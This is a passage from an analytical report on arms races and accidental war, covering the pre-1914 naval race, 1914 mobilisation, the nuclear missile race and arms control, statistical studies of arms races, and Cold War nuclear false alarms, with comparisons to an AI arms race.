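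Britain responded as the second link predicts. It brought battleships home from distant stations and settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, which removed the third parties on whom Tirpitz had relied. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, whose speed and guns made all older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany began to build dreadnoughts too, and in 1909 British ministers came to fear that it was secretly building faster than its published programme. The Admiralty wanted six new ships and ministers who hoped to save money offered four, but after a public outcry the government ordered eight. Germany had far fewer dreadnoughts in 1912 than the alarmists had forecast.

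The evidence for the third link is weaker. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should destroy the German fleet in harbour, as it had attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. The king thought the idea was mad. Germans took the danger seriously, and in January 1907 a rumour that Fisher was coming led parents in Kiel to keep their children home from school. But no British government ordered such an attack. By 1912 Germany was falling behind and moving money to its army, and in 1914 Britain had about 29 modern capital ships to Germany's 17. The naval race helped put Britain on the side of France and Russia, but the war started on land.

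German leaders did take the fleet into account when they discussed the timing of a war. *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) describes a "war council" in December 1912 at which the Kaiser and his commanders put off a general war until Germany had enlarged its army and widened the canal between the Baltic and the North Sea for dreadnoughts. The canal was ready in the summer of 1914. Many historians doubt that the meeting set a date for war, but the discussion sounds more like preparation for a war of choice than fear of an imminent attack.

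Domestic politics also played a part. The German Navy League attracted a huge membership, and steel firms profited from the ships. The historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's rulers had turned to expansion partly because they felt insecure at home, and that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg, an American historian of international politics, denies that domestic pressure drove Germany to expand, while the historian Stephen Schuker thinks that much of Fischer's case survives.

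### The mobilisation plans of 1914

On land, the advantage of moving first was much greater. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Under the Schlieffen Plan, it would leave its eastern border thinly defended, send most of its army through Belgium to defeat France, and then turn on Russia. This could work only if Germany was well ahead in France before the slower Russian army had assembled. German troops also had to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilising, so Germany could not carry out its mobilisation plan without attacking.

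Every major army had some version of this preference for attack. *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984) gives examples from across Europe, including Belgian officers who wanted their small country to strike first. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, used a calculation to argue that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each man fires one shot a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. At ten shots a minute, their lead grows to 10,000. Foch did not account for the attackers having to cross open ground while the defenders fired from trenches.

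Van Evera argues that this belief made every move in a crisis more dangerous. If attack is easy, a small lead in troops lets a state conquer much more territory, so even a short head start is valuable. Its value depends on how secretly a state can mobilise, how much this changes the balance of forces, and how much territory the change allows it to take or hold. If any of these is zero, a state gains nothing by going first.

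After a Serbian nationalist killed the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June 1914, Germany promised to support Austria against Serbia, and Russia decided to stand by Serbia. The last week of the crisis went as follows.

1. On 24 and 25 July, Russian leaders agreed on secret preparations that would speed up a later mobilisation.
2. German intelligence noticed. On 28 July, Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, warned that Germany's position was getting worse every day.
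3. On 29 July, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria. At three the next morning he demanded that Austria accept a negotiated settlement.
4. Later on 30 July, Russia ordered general mobilisation.
5. On 1 August, Germany mobilised and declared war on Russia.

That afternoon the Kaiser, who briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, asked Moltke to send the whole army east instead. Moltke replied that nobody could change the plan. HistoryNet points out that the railway staff practised rerouting trains every year, and that Moltke did not ask their chief whether the change was possible. At that moment, his certainty that the plan was fixed mattered more than the timetables.

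### Whether leaders knew what they were risking

In *The Guns of August* (1962), the American writer Barbara Tuchman described how heads of state in 1914 tried to back away from war while military schedules pushed them toward it. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor called this "war by timetable". If they were right, any military system that moves faster than diplomacy, including one run by software, could push leaders into a war they are trying to avoid.

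Trachtenberg thinks this excuses the politicians too easily. Russian leaders hid their preparations because they knew Germany might respond, and they understood what would follow if it did. He accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut short talks that might have succeeded, but those talks had started only because the military steps had made war look likely. Bethmann thought Russia was bluffing until 29 July, when the partial mobilisation changed his mind. The deterrence paradox was present in this crisis even without weapons that could fire by themselves, because the same step that made Russia's threat believable also put pressure on Germany to act before it was too late.

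Other evidence suggests that leaders knew the danger. Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, finds that decision makers in every country recognised the hazards. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, quotes Bethmann admitting privately in 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". Bethmann recalled his generals telling him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but that in two years it could not.

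Scholars disagree about whether Germany was unusual in this. Trachtenberg finds that some French and Russian officers also believed they would never have a better chance. The political scientist Dale Copeland replies that France and Russia would have preferred peace and prepared because they correctly expected a German attack, while Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement. If Copeland is right, 1914 fits the deterrence model better than the spiral model, and restraint by Germany's rivals would not have prevented war. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* notes that every consensus in more than a century of debate has been short-lived.

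The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey goes further than Trachtenberg. In *The Causes of War*, first published in 1973, he claims that no wars are accidental. According to *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the 2025 edition, Blainey argues that leaders choose to fight, usually because both sides are too optimistic about winning, but do not intend the war to be as long and bloody as it becomes. The Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch had predicted in the 1890s that soldiers would have to dig trenches along enormous fronts, but policymakers ignored him. The political scientist Keir Lieber, however, argued in 2007 that German planners expected a long and costly war.

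Blainey's objection only partly weakens the argument about AI. His rule allows for some wars that this report counts as accidental, because a government that ordered a strike on a false warning would still be choosing to fight. His evidence also comes mostly from centuries in which armies took days or weeks to move. But he is right about 1914, when no sensor failed and no officer started the war without orders. That war was either preventive or the result of inadvertent escalation. It supports the second and third links and part of the fourth, but it is not an example of the fifth.

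### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A month later a committee advising President Eisenhower warned that American bombers might soon be vulnerable to a surprise missile attack. In 1957 and 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

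Khrushchev was bluffing about the size of the Soviet missile force. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was so large and awkward that the Soviet Union put very few into service. American U-2 spy planes had found little sign of a large force, but they had photographed only part of the country, and Eisenhower did not want to reveal his source. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960 and won. Photographs from the first spy satellites then largely settled the question. In September 1961 an American estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had, and the true number was probably in single figures.

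Fear explains how the build-up began. A government that could not see its rival's missiles had to assume they might exist, as Britain had done with German dreadnoughts in 1909. Fear explains less well why the Kennedy administration still planned 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on 41 submarines after the gap had disappeared. Domestic politics was a large part of the reason. Democrats had attacked Eisenhower as complacent, so they could not easily cut the programme. The air force, which would operate the land-based missiles, had produced the highest estimates of Soviet strength, while the army and navy, which competed with it for money, had produced much lower ones. The final number of Minuteman missiles was a compromise with the air force, which wanted many more.

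Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. His statement supports the second link, though he had a reason to blame bad information for a decision he had also made under political pressure.

The American build-up, which a Soviet bluff had set off, also frightened the Soviet Union and helped to produce a real Soviet build-up. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his weakness in long-range ones. When the United States forced him to remove them, Soviet leaders decided to catch up, and by about 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans.

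For a few years the United States also had the large first-strike advantage that the third link requires. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen studied a surprise attack that might have destroyed most of the small Soviet force. Kennedy did not order it, and the United States had not attacked during its earlier nuclear monopoly either. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, judges that the most important reason was probably Americans' strong moral aversion to starting wars. Waltz would add that nobody could promise to destroy every Soviet weapon. Under either explanation, the advantage of striking first was not enough by itself to cause a strike.

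### Multiple warheads and the 1972 treaty

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. American engineers responded by putting several warheads on each missile, with every warhead aimed at a different target, to overwhelm the interceptors. The United States deployed the first of these missiles in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the middle of the decade.

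Putting several warheads on each missile made a first strike more advantageous. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and one warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo. An attacker who sends two warheads to each silo can expect to destroy 96 per cent of them. If each missile carries one warhead, this takes 2,000 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. If each carries ten, it takes only 200, leaving the attacker with 800 missiles and the victim with about 40. Both sides therefore have more reason to fear striking second, even though they start with equal numbers of missiles.

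In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side only two small areas of missile defence, and later only one. They wanted to limit defences because these could make a first strike more tempting and gave the rival a reason to build more missiles. A separate agreement froze the number of launchers, but neither agreement limited warheads. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, although the number of launchers hardly changed.

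The Americans kept adding warheads to their missiles after both sides had agreed to do without missile defences, so fear of Soviet defences cannot explain the additions. Officers wanted to cover more targets, and an administration that had just accepted a freeze on launchers needed to show critics at home that the country was not falling behind. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the 1972 agreements, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple warheads. By then the Soviet Union was testing its own, and because its missiles were larger, they could carry more.

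Some strategists in the United States concluded in the late 1970s that Soviet missiles could soon destroy nearly all American missile silos. A commission that reported to President Reagan in 1983 was less worried, because submarines and bombers would survive to retaliate. It recommended a small missile with a single warhead, which would be a less tempting target. Silos no longer protected missiles as well as they once had, but the submarines and bombers kept the Soviet Union from gaining much by striking first.

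The negotiators also found a way to limit missiles with multiple warheads, even though satellites could photograph a silo but not the warheads inside the missile. Under a second agreement, signed in 1979, every missile of a type that had ever been tested with multiple warheads counted as having them. The United States never ratified the agreement, but both governments mostly kept to its limits for several years.

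### How the missile race wound down

Some analysts doubt that fear drove this race. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter showed that American forecasts in the 1960s had often underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, and that American spending on strategic forces had fallen while the Soviet force grew. In a spiral, each side would have exaggerated the threat and overreacted to it. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, complained that the Soviet Union kept building whether the United States built or cut. Others, such as the historian Richard Pipes, thought Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. On this view, Soviet ambition sustained the race, and only strength could restrain it.

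Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, made that view harder to defend. He believed the Soviet Union could not make itself safe by making other countries less safe. In 1987 he agreed to a treaty that banned a class of shorter-range missiles, and he let American inspectors watch the Soviet Union destroy its missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States destroyed 846. He later also cut the army, which Kydd used as an example of a costly signal. In 1991 the two countries signed a treaty to reduce their long-range forces as well.

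Americans who credit Reagan argue that his build-up, and especially his 1983 plan for a missile shield, showed Soviet leaders that they could not afford to compete. The Soviet Union was spending perhaps 15 per cent or more of its national output on its armed forces, a very heavy burden in Richardson's terms. But the burden had been heavy for years under leaders who did not make such cuts. Gorbachev also insisted at first that the United States give up the shield before he would sign anything. He dropped this condition in early 1987, after Soviet scientists argued that cheap countermeasures would defeat it. This suggests that he became more willing to agree as he became less afraid, and that the change of leader mattered at least as much as pressure.

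The missile race supports the second link strongly for the early 1960s and more weakly after that. It gives the third link less support, because submarines kept retaliation secure even as multiple warheads made silos more vulnerable. The superpowers never fought each other directly, as Waltz's theory predicts, but that outcome would also be likely if the yearly risk had been small and both countries had been fairly lucky.

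### Counting races and wars

Three cases are too few to show whether arms races make war more likely, so political scientists have studied larger sets of disputes. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) estimated how fast each major power's military spending was growing before it entered a serious dispute, then multiplied the two rivals' rates to get a score. A high score was meant to show that both had been arming quickly. Wallace found that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (82 per cent), compared with 3 of the 71 others (4 per cent).

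Critics soon attacked the result, including Weede (1980) in a comment also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*. Much of the argument concerned the two world wars. Wallace counted each pair of enemies as a separate case, so a single war could confirm the theory several times. Germany and Austria-Hungary fighting Britain, France and Russia, for example, would make six pairs. He also included pairs that began fighting during a larger war, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945.

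The score also had problems. Wallace multiplied the two states' rates of spending growth, so a pair growing at 30 and 3 per cent a year would score 90, about the same as a pair each growing at 9.5 per cent, although the first pair is not obviously in a race. Other researchers could not reproduce his scores because he had not published enough about how he calculated them.

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, repeated the test for major powers between 1816 and 1970 with a simpler measure and combined many of the pairs. Only a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with about one in eight of the rest. With so few wars, that difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the wars did not follow a mutual build-up.

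Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by testing different measures of arming on different lists of disputes. In one test, 14 of 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26 per cent), compared with 17 of 204 others (8 per cent). If there were no connection, a gap this large would appear less than once in a thousand tries. The result held up when Sample removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. Many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had recorded as peaceful were between countries that were at war with each other within five years. But 39 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, so an arms race is far from a reliable sign that war is coming. Sample's later research suggests that nuclear weapons may weaken the connection.

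All these studies started with disputes, where deterrence had already failed. Suppose that a build-up prevents nine disputes out of ten, but the tenth becomes a war because the enemies are so determined. A researcher who looks only at disputes will see a build-up followed by a war and miss the nine successes. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore identified arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993 without first looking for disputes. They found that arms races were associated with more disputes as well as more wars, the opposite of what deterrence should produce.

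This is the best statistical evidence against the hope behind the first link, but it covers races in which both sides arm. A state that builds up alone may fare differently. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro studied military spending more generally and found that even sharp increases produce only modest gains in deterrence. Those gains might be worth having if the weapons added no new danger.

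### Rivalry as a cause of both

Rival states may build up arms and go to war for the same reason, such as a territorial dispute. The arms race would then be a symptom of the dispute rather than a cause of war, and ending it would not make the states safer. The invented numbers below describe a world in which arms races have no effect on war.

| | Disputes after a race | Wars | Disputes without a race | Wars |
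|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-standing rivals** | 60 | 15 (25%) | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| **Other states** | 20 | 1 (5%) | 380 | 19 (5%) |
| **All states** | 80 | 16 (20%) | 420 | 29 (7%) |

Among rivals, war is equally likely with or without an arms race, and the same is true among other states. But because most races are between rivals, the bottom row makes racing appear to almost triple the risk of war, which is close to the ratio Sample found.

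The expectation of war can also cause an arms race. A government that expects a war in three years will start arming now, and its rival will probably notice and do the same. The race then comes before the war without having caused it.

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that the field needed to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing rivals with other rivals, and by using a statistical model that treated the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate steps. Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl found in *Just Part of the Game?* (2011) that arms races happen mostly between rivals, and that a race is associated with a higher risk of war mainly when the two states are already in a long rivalry.

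Racing may still do some harm of its own, but no statistical method can fully separate that harm from the effects of hostility, because nobody can measure how much two governments hate or fear each other. An AI race between friendly states would probably be harmless, but one between the United States and China, which already disagree about Taiwan, is closer to the cases in which the danger appears. The statistics also cover wars of every kind, so they cannot show whether arms races lead to accidental wars in particular, and there are almost no accidental wars with which to test that.

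### How rare pre-emptive wars are

If the third link holds, states will sometimes attack because they fear the enemy is about to. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three such wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. In all three, the attacker also had other reasons to fight.

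Reiter thought that political consequences usually deter governments from striking first. A state that attacks first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies and support at home. In October 1973 the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, learned that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Lehmann recounts that she decided against a pre-emptive strike, which avoided alienating the United States. In 1914, French leaders wanted Germany to attack first. Trachtenberg writes that the French cabinet was satisfied when Germany declared war, because the declaration would unite France and help to bring Britain into the war.

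Weapons that reward a first strike have existed for much of the past two centuries, but governments have rarely acted on the incentive. This is a serious problem for the view that such weapons regularly cause wars. The link still cannot be dismissed, for three reasons. First, the short list of wars that began this way includes one of the deadliest in history. Second, the list would be longer under Van Evera's definition, which also counts a government that mobilises first out of fear, even if it does not shoot first. Third, the list does not show how dangerous the worst crises are. If only ten crises since 1816 had combined real fear with a large first-strike advantage, the three wars on the list would mean a 30 per cent chance of war in each.

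Using some AI weapons may also do a government less political harm. A government that disables a rival's drones with a cyberattack kills nobody and can deny responsibility, so it may worry less about looking like the aggressor. Its rival may still treat the attack as the start of a war. There are too few cases to test this argument, but it is a better reason to worry about the third link than the general claim that an advantage for the attacker leads to war.

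### What carries over from missiles to AI

In his 1958 essay *Arms Races*, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished races in numbers from races in quality. He thought a race in quality might be a desirable form of competition for the superpowers, at least compared with limited wars. He reasoned that people eventually refuse to bear the burden of ever larger forces, while a new invention tends to bring the two sides back to near equality. The AI race is mostly one in quality, so by this argument it should be safer. But Huntington assumed that a rival could copy an invention before its owner used it to win, and those who expect AI to improve itself rapidly doubt that there would be time.

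The missile gap is a less comforting precedent. Americans wrongly believed for about four years that the Soviets were ahead in missiles, until satellites let them count. Satellites are little help with software, so a similar mistake about AI could last longer. The SALT II counting rule of 1979 suggests a partial remedy. Governments could agree to count every drone of a given type as autonomous if anyone has tested that type without human control. But the rule would depend on detecting the tests, and a software trial in a laboratory is much easier to hide than a missile test.

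| | Nuclear race | AI race |
|---|---|---|
| **Can arms be counted?** | Silos, bombers and submarines can, from satellites. Warheads need agreed rules or inspections. | Large drones and data centres can, roughly. Software and its abilities cannot. |
| **Can limits be verified?** | Mostly, once both sides accepted satellites and then inspectors. | Perhaps for hardware. Hardly for autonomy, which an update can change. |
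| **Cost of entry** | Very high, with years of work on uranium or plutonium. | Low for small armed drones, very high for the most capable models. |
| **Number of actors** | Two states dominated. Nine have nuclear weapons today. | Dozens of states, as well as armed groups and criminals. |
| **Role of private firms** | They built weapons to government order. | They develop most of the technology, largely for civilian customers. |
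| **Speed of change** | Years for a new missile. | Months or less for new software. |
| **Secure retaliation** | Yes, mainly from submarines. | No clear equivalent. Nuclear forces deter the largest attacks, but a first blow might disable drones and networks. |

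## History: false alarms and near-accidents with nuclear forces

Leaders chose each step towards war in 1914, so the First World War is poor evidence about whether errors start wars. Nuclear forces provide a better test of the argument's last two links. The nuclear powers left themselves only minutes to decide on retaliation, and their warning systems repeatedly gave false alarms. None of these false alarms started a war, but scholars disagree about whether that was due to safeguards or luck.

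### Launch on warning, delegated authority and Perimeter

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take about ten minutes. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, American radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet attack in the early 1960s, and satellites later raised this to 25 to 30 minutes. Even so, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, understood that the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

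Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. In the last section's multiple-warhead example, a surprise attack left the victim with about 40 of its 1,000 missiles. If the victim launched on warning, it could fire all 1,000, so an attacker would have much less to gain. But nobody can recall a missile after launch, so a government that launched on a false warning would start a war.

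Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a leading analyst of nuclear command, thought that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s. War planners had by then adopted an option to launch while an attack was under way, which made it harder to keep the older practice of first confirming that the attack was real. Analysts disagree about whether the Soviet Union also planned to launch under attack. Some hold that its geography left too little time, and that it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own soil. The National Security Archive (2025) published a CIA report that it considers proof of a Soviet launch-on-warning doctrine, but the passages it quotes instead describe a "strong bias for preemption" if Soviet commanders judged that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons.

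Leaders also feared that an attack would kill them before they could give any order. President Eisenhower therefore authorised some American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the "dead hand". If nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the political and military leaders had been lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles in their silos.

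Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The most important uncertainty is how much freedom the officers in the bunker had. If they could refuse to fire, Perimeter was an extreme form of delegation, but if they only followed a checklist, it was close to automatic. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service.

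Experts disagree about whether Perimeter made an accident more likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that it made leaders less hasty, because they could wait out a doubtful warning knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. Blair was uneasy that it relied on so few people and so much automation. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which limited its value as a deterrent.

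### The submarine B-59, October 1962

On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. They dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. The United States had sent Moscow a description of these signals, but the submarine commanders later said they had never received it. Extreme heat and equipment breakdowns had already worn down the crews of the Soviet submarines (National Security Archive, 2012).

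That night B-59 had to surface to charge its batteries. When the captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower, planes were passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, shining searchlights and firing their cannon. According to testimony collected by the National Security Archive (2022), Savitsky thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo.

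A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below at once. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. The misunderstanding lasted a couple of minutes, and nobody outside the submarine could have corrected it.

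In his only public account, from 1997, Arkhipov did not mention an order to use the nuclear torpedo or his own part in stopping it. Those details come from men who did not witness the exchange on the tower, one of whom commanded a different submarine. He did say that a captain in that position might have dived by instinct and then never asked whether the planes were shooting at him or past him.

### American computer errors in 1979 and 1980

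Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. The data came from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. Software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live display, though press reports blamed a technician for loading a training tape. NORAD's commander later said that the precise failure could not be reproduced.

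Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Bomber crews boarded their planes. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that after six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and the leaders assessing the threat decided against retaliation. Officers also checked with the radar sites, which had detected no attack. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the same organisation adds that some people doubted the warning from the beginning because tensions were low.

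The error also worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials replied curtly, calling parts of his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser who disliked the reply, wrote that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the US false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to show that the lines were working. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the night of 3 June in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

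1. At 2:25 a.m. screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed 200.
2. At 2:27 the command ordered bomber crews to board their planes and start the engines.
3. At 2:28 NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything.
4. At 2:31 the screens showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
5. At 2:49 a duty officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level conference, although every command post already thought the data were false. Two minutes later an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.
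6. At 2:58 Strategic Air Command ended its alert, 33 minutes after the first false reading.

The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same computers to find its cause. Bomber crews started their engines again, and Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other centres had agreed there was no attack.

In a well-known story about one of these alarms, Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, connects the story in his memoirs with the exercise tape of 1979. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the time of the call.

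Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that another malfunction might well cause another false alert, but that human safeguards left no chance of an irreversible step. Podvig is less confident in those safeguards. Officers could see that the satellites and radars showed no attack, yet they still gave weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists required it. Podvig concludes that having a person in the loop "does not really guarantee anything".

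### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Its radars gave about 15 minutes' warning, and it had just added satellites meant to double that. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, argue that the satellites' view of an American missile base in Montana happened to line up with the sun. High clouds then reflected sunlight into the sensors, and the computer misidentified it as the flame of a missile. It reported one launch, then more, up to five in total.

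Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to say whether the warning was valid. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a false alarm. His superiors later investigated him, and he thought they wanted a scapegoat for a system the government had rushed into service.

Horowitz probably overstates the risk when he writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Several higher command centres stood between Petrov and any decision to launch, and the General Staff accepted his judgement immediately. The radars would also have shown no missiles a few minutes later. But nobody knows what those officers would have done if he had told them the attack was real. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that a reflection could not blind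 both at once.

### Able Archer, November 1983

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. No machine failed, but Soviet leaders may have mistaken the exercise for cover for a real attack. That account came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain. He said that Moscow had sent its agents telegrams expressing alarm, and he linked them to RYaN, a Soviet project to detect preparations for a surprise attack.

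The historian Simon Miles tested this against archives from the former Warsaw Pact in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. He found that RYaN was still a research project, whose staff did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. East German officers knew the script of the exercise beforehand, and a spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Some Soviet forces went on alert, but they ended it on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to the use of nuclear weapons. When the Politburo met on 15 November, it discussed domestic matters.

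The evidence on the other side comes mainly from American intelligence. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against matching it. He wrote in 1989 that one Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", and asked what might have happened if American forces had gone on alert too. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the Soviet Union had been "genuinely worried".

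These findings conflict less than they seem to. Miles shows that the top leaders probably did not fear an imminent attack, though the most important Soviet files remain closed. Perroots described what air units in Central Europe did. Units can prepare for war while their leaders stay calm, and if the other side responds in kind, the leaders may soon face a real crisis. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's case but suggests that Petrov's alarm may be better evidence of how the two sides would behave in a crisis, because officers had to respond to an apparent attack.

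### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia thought its height and range resembled those of a submarine-launched American Trident missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar crew had not received the notice. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", which he would use to authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes the radar showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

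A former CIA official called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, according to Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). Two specialists quoted in the BBC's *Somebody perhaps decided to test us* (2026) disagree. Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten and suggests that officials may have staged the briefcase scene the next day. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian nuclear expert, saw no danger.

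### Sound safeguards or good luck

Scott Sagan examined the American false alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". The theory holds that some systems are so complex, and their parts so closely linked, that serious accidents will happen sooner or later however careful the staff are. Safety features can create new ways to fail, as when NORAD's message, meant to show that the lines were working, carried the false warning of an attack to every command centre. Sagan also argued that military organisations learn poorly from such events because they blame a cheap chip or a careless technician instead of the design. He thought the alarms could have ended worse if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time.

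Blair worried most about how quickly the launch procedure had to work. An officer with a few minutes and a checklist has little chance to notice that the checklist does not fit the situation. Blair and others therefore proposed taking land-based missiles off high alert, so that nobody could launch them within minutes of a false warning. But a real attack might then destroy more of them.

Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, reviewed the best-known close calls and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He argued that disaster was avoided because the people in charge of nuclear weapons have nearly always been careful, not because of luck. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* reviewed similar evidence and concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol.

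The two sides differ mainly about what would have happened if one person had acted differently. For the computer errors, Tertrais has the better case. Other sensors contradicted the false data within minutes, and the steps officers took, such as starting engines, were easy to reverse. But of the six cases, only B-59 occurred during an acute crisis, and there the checks depended on the officers who happened to be on the tower. A government that already expects an attack has reason to believe a warning it would otherwise dismiss, as the earlier calculation with alarms showed.

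Errors can also kill people without starting a war. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Miles quotes a KGB chief who said everything had pointed to a spy plane. Relations became much worse, but neither side attacked the other, and in November the Politburo decided not to shoot down the next aircraft that strayed.

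### What a record without a war can prove

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, ending the American monopoly. The table shows the probability of avoiding an accidental nuclear war for the 77 years since then, at different levels of yearly risk.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no accidental nuclear war in 77 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |

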